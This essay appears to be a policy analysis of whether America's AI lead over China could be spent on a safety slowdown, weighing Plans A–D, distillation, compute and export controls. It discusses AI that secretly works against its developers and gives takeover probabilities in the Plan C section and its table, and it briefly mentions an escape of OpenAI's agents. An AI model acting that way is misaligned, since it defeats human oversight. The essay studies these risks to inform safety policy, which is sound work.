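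Plans B and C both depend on a lead. In Plan B, which Marsh describes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. AI systems would do much of this research. The main measurements put the present lead well below a year, so the government would first have to widen it, which Marsh expects to involve sabotaging Chinese projects. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would also be long enough for Plan B.

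Plan C needs much less. Under this plan, the leading company takes safety seriously and uses its own lead for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for such a company from Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They assume a lead of one to 12 months, which covers most estimates of the US–China gap.

Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company continue AI development at least until AI roughly tripled the labour going into AI research. (Progress might speed up by less, since experiments also need compute.) From about that point, they expect AI to be very useful for safety work, but also capable enough to cause serious harm if it secretly worked against its developers.

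The company would pause later, once its AI could take over both AI research and safety research. It would use the pause to make that AI trustworthy and better at safety work, especially on problems whose answers are hard for people to check. It would then let the AI manage the development of its successors. Greenblatt and Larsen think a deliberate handover would be safer than a gradual one in which people lose track of events.

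The pause can't use up the whole lead, because the AI would need some of it to develop its successors safely. With a seven-month lead and two months in reserve, the pause could last five months. That is too short for some projects, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), which might let people keep up with AI. The summary quotes a low-confidence guess that emulation would take three to five years even with a huge effort, and calls it "almost hopeless in Plan C".

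The company could also use its AI to gain more time, for instance by having it design ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrate the risks clearly enough to persuade governments to act. If that failed, the company could let a competitor overtake it and offer its safety methods to the new leader. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would accept this, but it would allow a pause to continue after the lead ran out.

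Greenblatt and Larsen do not present Plan C as safe. Their roadmap says that an AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome.

### How much time each plan adds

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated how much time each plan would leave between AI that can replace human programmers and AI that could take over the world. His estimates, reported by Hamamoto, assume that work on each plan starts in early 2029. The table also shows how much longer this period would be than under Plan D, an unrestrained race. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C in which domestic regulation slows American companies.

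| Plan | Who slows down | Length of the stage | Time added to Plan D | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nobody | 1 year | None | 25% |
| C | The leading company | 1.1 years | About 1 month | 40% |
| C+ | American companies, under regulation | 1.5 years | 6 months | 45% |
| B | America, while sabotaging China | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | 50% |
| A | America and China, under a verified agreement | 6 years | 5 years | 72% |

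If Chinese developers kept up their normal pace, a lead of 1.5 or 4 months would cover the extra time Plan C needs, but not Plan C+. A lead of 7 or 8 months would cover both, with little left over. Plans A and B need far more time than America's present lead provides. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and an estimate of one extra month could easily be wrong by a month.

The chance of avoiding a takeover depends on what developers do during the stage as well as how long it lasts. The stage is about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet Lifland thinks the chance is 15 percentage points higher. Under Plan D, developers may devote as little as 1% of their resources to safety. The stage is six times as long under Plan A as under Plan D, but Plan A allows 5,000 times as many years of work by safety researchers and 200,000 times as much computing for safety.

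The project's members disagree about how much a short slowdown would achieve. Larsen and the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, Lifland and a colleague at about 50%, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Someone with Greenblatt's view has a much stronger reason to use a few months of lead for safety work than someone who expects even that slowdown to fail.

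### Why one company cannot spend the national lead

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. The AI Futures Project had expected the leading companies to be three to nine months apart, but when it checked its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against events, it found they were zero to two months apart. A company with a two-month lead that stopped for three months would fall a month behind its nearest rival, even if Chinese companies were still far behind.

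The main American companies can therefore use the US–China gap for safety work only if they slow down together, through regulation or an agreement among themselves. Whether they do is the practical difference between Plan C and Plan C+. Lifland's definitions reflect this difference by requiring a slowdown of at least one month for Plan C and at least two for Plan C+.

Regulation can slow development without stopping it. In the scenario's Plan C, companies tell the president that they could spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China. If progress slowed in proportion to compute, s would be 0.8, and a seven-month lead would last almost three years. In September, Kokotajlo proposed a larger shift to a Senate subcommittee. He said the leading companies use around half of their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would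 slow the race significantly. On the same assumption, s would be 0.2, and the lead would last just under nine months.

### Using the lead to reach an agreement

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, America and China agree in 2029 to pause all new training runs while inspectors check each other's data centres. Neither country has to use up a lead to get the delay, because both stop. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario favours a delay of more than 25 years, or restricting the supply of computing power, which might provide a delay of 15 to 30 years.

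The project's comparison also mentions a "Domestic-first Plan A", in which America regulates its own companies before reaching an agreement with China. Hamamoto thinks the project's August proposals are the beginnings of this plan. They include a temporary pause in improving frontier models and a requirement to use perhaps 25% of compute for safety work that outsiders can inspect.

Plan A would need a lead only until an agreement took effect. If American developers worked at half speed, a seven-month lead would give the two governments 14 months to negotiate, and a four-month lead would give them eight. Once both countries had stopped, s and r would both be zero and the lead would stop shrinking. The danger is that the talks fail after America has used up its lead. The project team gives the plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

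One of the August proposals would use up much of the American advantage immediately. It would let companies automate AI research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. If America leads by seven months and American companies release models two months after training them, the best model they could use for research would be about as good as the best Chinese one, though they would still have more computing power. Under Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, the models they could use for research would still be several months ahead of China's.

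## Would the lead survive if American developers slowed down?

If American developers stopped with a six-month lead, the lead would probably last somewhat longer than six months. Chinese developers get part of their progress from American models, and they would find less to copy as they caught up. The extra time depends on how fast they could advance without American help. The few available figures range from half to three quarters of their usual pace, but these are rough guesses about different kinds of help.

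### Homegrown and US-derived progress

tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. That is safe only if China can't catch up in the meantime, so they ask where Chinese capabilities come from. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments, espionage, people returning from American companies, and help from American models.

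If Chinese developers made all their progress without relying on American models, an American slowdown would not affect them, and they would catch up and then take the lead. If they did rely on American models, they would slow down too, because a model gains little from training on another model's answers once the two are about equally good.

The slowdown formula in the previous section kept the Chinese pace constant. To allow for dependence, suppose instead that

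Chinese pace = h + d × (current lead / starting lead)

Here h is China's homegrown pace and d is what American help adds to it at the start. They sum to 1, the normal American pace, so the lead is steady until America slows down. American help shrinks as the lead shrinks. The table applies this to a six-month lead.

| Homegrown share of the Chinese pace | American developers stop | American developers work at half speed |
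|---|---|---|
| 100% | China level after 6 months | China level after 12 months |
| 60% | China level after 7.7 months | China level after 24 months |
| 40% | China level after 9.2 months | Never level; the lead settles at 1 month |
| 0% | Never level, but the lead is under 1 month within a year | Never level; the lead settles at 3 months |

If American developers stopped completely, Chinese dependence on their models would extend the lead only slightly, because Chinese developers could go on copying the models that already exist. With a homegrown share of 60%, the lead would last less than two months longer. If American developers instead slowed to half speed, the same dependence would double the time before the lead disappeared, from 12 months to 24. Some lead would survive indefinitely if they kept moving faster than the Chinese homegrown pace.

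Slowing down would achieve much more if American developers also cut off the help. If 60% of China's progress is homegrown and American help ended on the first day, China would need 10 months to catch a frontier that had stopped moving and five years to catch one moving at half speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation for this reason. They think it plausibly has a large influence on Chinese models and is easier to stop than the other channels.

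The table assumes that the help Chinese developers get from American work shrinks in proportion to the lead. If they could instead copy at full speed until they had nearly caught up, the lead would shrink faster than the table shows.

### Help that would continue during a slowdown

Some American help to China would not shrink. Smuggled chips run just as fast whether or not American developers are training new models. Companies that build training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score, might sell more of them to China if American demand fell. American models would also remain useful as research assistants, although they would stop getting better.

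Espionage could erase the lead in one step. Harjas notes that in July the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. This falls well short of copying a model's parameters, but a foreign intelligence service would have far more resources than a start-up. A commenter in the thread started by Abu Baker points out that in the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese developers are six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind after stealing an American model.

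A slowdown would leave existing models exposed to theft for longer, but Parrack argues that it would also give companies time to secure them. The net effect depends on whether the companies use the time that way. Parrack says they are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need government help.

### How much does distillation contribute?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month joint investigation. They found that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. They also wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind, especially in cyber skills.

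The investigation mainly concerned why American companies adopt Chinese models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they chose a Chinese model but can't know how its developer trained it. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, who may know more but are parties to the dispute. The phrase "much of" is also too vague to use in a forecast.

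NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) had gone further in September, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say this makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but don't say by how much.

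AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and recruitment notices. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. Because the evidence comes from Chinese sources, it is hard to dismiss the practice as something Americans made up, although how much it affects the gap is a separate question.

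If distillation explained most of the progress, the companies that distilled most should tend to have the best models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's counts of the exchanges that Chinese companies had with Claude through fraudulent accounts and similar means. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The comparison is weak because the counts are allegations, cover different periods and leave out other American models, but it does not support the idea that more copying produces a better model.

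The timing doesn't fit well either. In SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index, the US lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around when the agencies say the campaigns began, and the lead grew while the campaigns continued. The agencies say "at least", so the campaigns may have started earlier. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and that benchmarks can't separate distilled gains from homegrown ones.

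Two models suggest that Chinese developers can make considerable progress without copying American ones. The first is ByteDance's, which was the best Chinese model on Arena in March. ByteDance is not among the six companies the agencies named, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, has warned that relying on distillation may hurt China, according to the Swedish news report *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026). The second is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview can. Z.ai probably had little chance to copy that restricted model directly, but it could have learned from other American models, including Claude Fable 5, which came out two months before GLM-5.3.

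### The efficiency explanation

Chinese developers may instead keep up by getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI describes this as the one strength of companies with little compute, citing DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models, which suggests that they value these models.

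The two explanations overlap because distillation saves compute. A company that trains on a stronger model's worked answers can skip some of the expensive trial and error that produced them, so it will look efficient to an analyst who compares only compute and test scores. But if the American frontier stopped advancing, a company with better training methods could keep improving, while one that relied on distillation would eventually run out of better answers to train on.

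Experts need longer to discuss the cause of the gap than its size. In September, Lambert interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, for *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). They spent about three minutes on how far behind Chinese models are and 13 on whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert's main takeaway from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both are about where AI is heading.

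### The difference in compute

Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With more compute, a company can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks, so Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both companies' AI is equally capable.

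On that estimate, a Chinese company relying on its own research would advance at about 53% of the American pace, and the lead would grow by more than five months a year. But on Epoch's index, the lead was about six months in both June 2025 and September 2026. Either Parrack's figure overstates how much compute speeds up progress, or something else makes up for the missing compute. Distillation could do that, but so could greater efficiency or knowing which methods have already worked for someone else.

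Parrack uses the same figures to argue that America has room to slow down. An American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast by the same rule of thumb. But these comparisons cover only each company's own research. A Chinese company that also copied American models could still catch up, so Parrack considers the lead illusory if China can distil or steal those models.

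Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies each had a quarter of the national total, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project and would do research about 1.5 times as fast. American companies would still have some room to slow down, but less than if they pooled their compute.

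America's lead in compute will probably grow in the short term. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI compute this year as Huawei's. The ratio between the two countries may differ, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. But if America added 25 units of compute for every unit China added, its total compute would rise from nine times China's towards 25 times.

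How fast it grows depends on chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Associated Press reporter Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that some Chinese companies had got round the export controls by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. Parekh says the rule requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, and gives existing centres 90 days to get a licence.

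Moonshot is especially exposed because most of its Nvidia computing power came from data centres outside China. It has already dropped a $150 million deal for access to chips in Indonesia. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace of improvement would fall by at least half.

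The effect may not last. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Chan reports that Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60% in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), and that its chief executive calls the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. An American slowdown of a few months would end before such efforts changed much, but one of several years would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up as well.

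### Forecasts of a nine-month lag

The nine-month figure in November's news reports seems to come from DeepSeek. Parekh, drawing on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, says that DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap internally in October and estimated that it could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies shut off distillation completely. Ahmed was probably repeating this estimate when he wrote in late November that the lag might reach nine months, so the two should not count as separate forecasts.

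People at DeepSeek know better than most outsiders what distillation contributes, and they had less reason to exaggerate among themselves than in public. But the estimate comes from a second-hand account of a conversation. It also covers only distillation and predates the November rule on rented chips. Losing both distillation and rented chips could widen the gap further.

Parekh's report of the estimate doesn't say how long the gap would take to widen. If it widened by three to six months over one year, Chinese developers would have moved at between half and three quarters of the American pace that year. What happened next would matter more for restraint. If the lag then stayed at nine months, Chinese developers would have returned to their usual pace, only further behind, and a full American stop could last nine months at most before the lead was gone. If the lag kept growing, the pace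 Chinese developers could sustain on their own would be slower than America's, and American developers could slow down somewhat without losing ground.

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Parekh writes that Chinese researchers told The Information that the companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and put a statistical fingerprint in their text. The companies are less likely to stop distillation completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that Chinese developers can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is much harder to prevent than direct extraction.

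### Who slows down, and what they hold back

The effect on China also depends on which companies slow down. If only one American company does, its rivals keep advancing the frontier and Chinese developers can copy them instead. They can switch quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day, according to SCSP. One company's restraint would therefore do little to slow China or shrink the national lead.

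If all the leading American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would eventually run short of better models to copy. The table describes this case. Abu Baker thinks a short slowdown of this kind requires only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. Those are the three main American contenders, but the agencies say Chinese developers also copied xAI's Grok.

The kind of restraint can matter as much as the number of companies that take part. If American companies delayed releases but kept training and using stronger models internally, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil, while American research would continue at full speed. The American lead in the best existing models would grow, even if the lead in released models shrank. But delaying releases would not address the dangers of using a model inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

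Parrack proposes nearly the reverse, that American companies cap the compute they spend on research but continue to deploy AI. That would reduce the danger from rapid internal progress and let the companies keep their customers, but it would leave the best models available for distillation. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could create a similar problem. If a company released the model during the wait, Chinese developers who got around the company's access controls could use the model for their own research before the company did.

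### How to detect dependence

The restrictions imposed this autumn are the best available test of how much Chinese developers depend on American help, and an early result is consistent with dependence. The commenter in Abu Baker's thread gives Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, a score of 162 on Epoch's index. The first American model to beat that score, GPT-5.5 Pro, was released six months earlier, whereas K3 was only 4.4 months behind at its launch in July. But the uncertainty in the scores is larger than this difference, and Moonshot could have collected much of its training data before September.

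Models released over the next few months will be more informative. The crackdown on distillation began in September, but existing overseas data centres have until about mid-February to get licences. Models trained mostly between those dates will have had much less distilled data but, in many cases, nearly as much rented compute. If they fall further behind, the loss of distilled data is the more likely cause. After February, it will be harder to separate the effects of the two restrictions.

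Comparing Chinese companies with one another could help show which factor matters most. If it is distillation, the six companies the agencies accused should lose ground to ByteDance. If it is rented chips, Moonshot should slow down more than companies with plenty of computing power in China.

Another sign would be whether Chinese models level off near the best released American model. If they repeatedly came close to it but seldom passed it, even while American companies were holding back stronger models, that would suggest they depend on American releases. If they passed it without slowing down, they would be relying mainly on their own work. Likewise, if a Chinese model showed an ability before any released American model did, it could not have copied that ability from one.

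Steady Chinese progress after the crackdown would be harder to interpret. It could mean that Chinese developers never needed American models much, or that they were still getting the outputs through resellers. Investigators would need to know how much distillation had stopped, but American companies can count only the attempts they detect.
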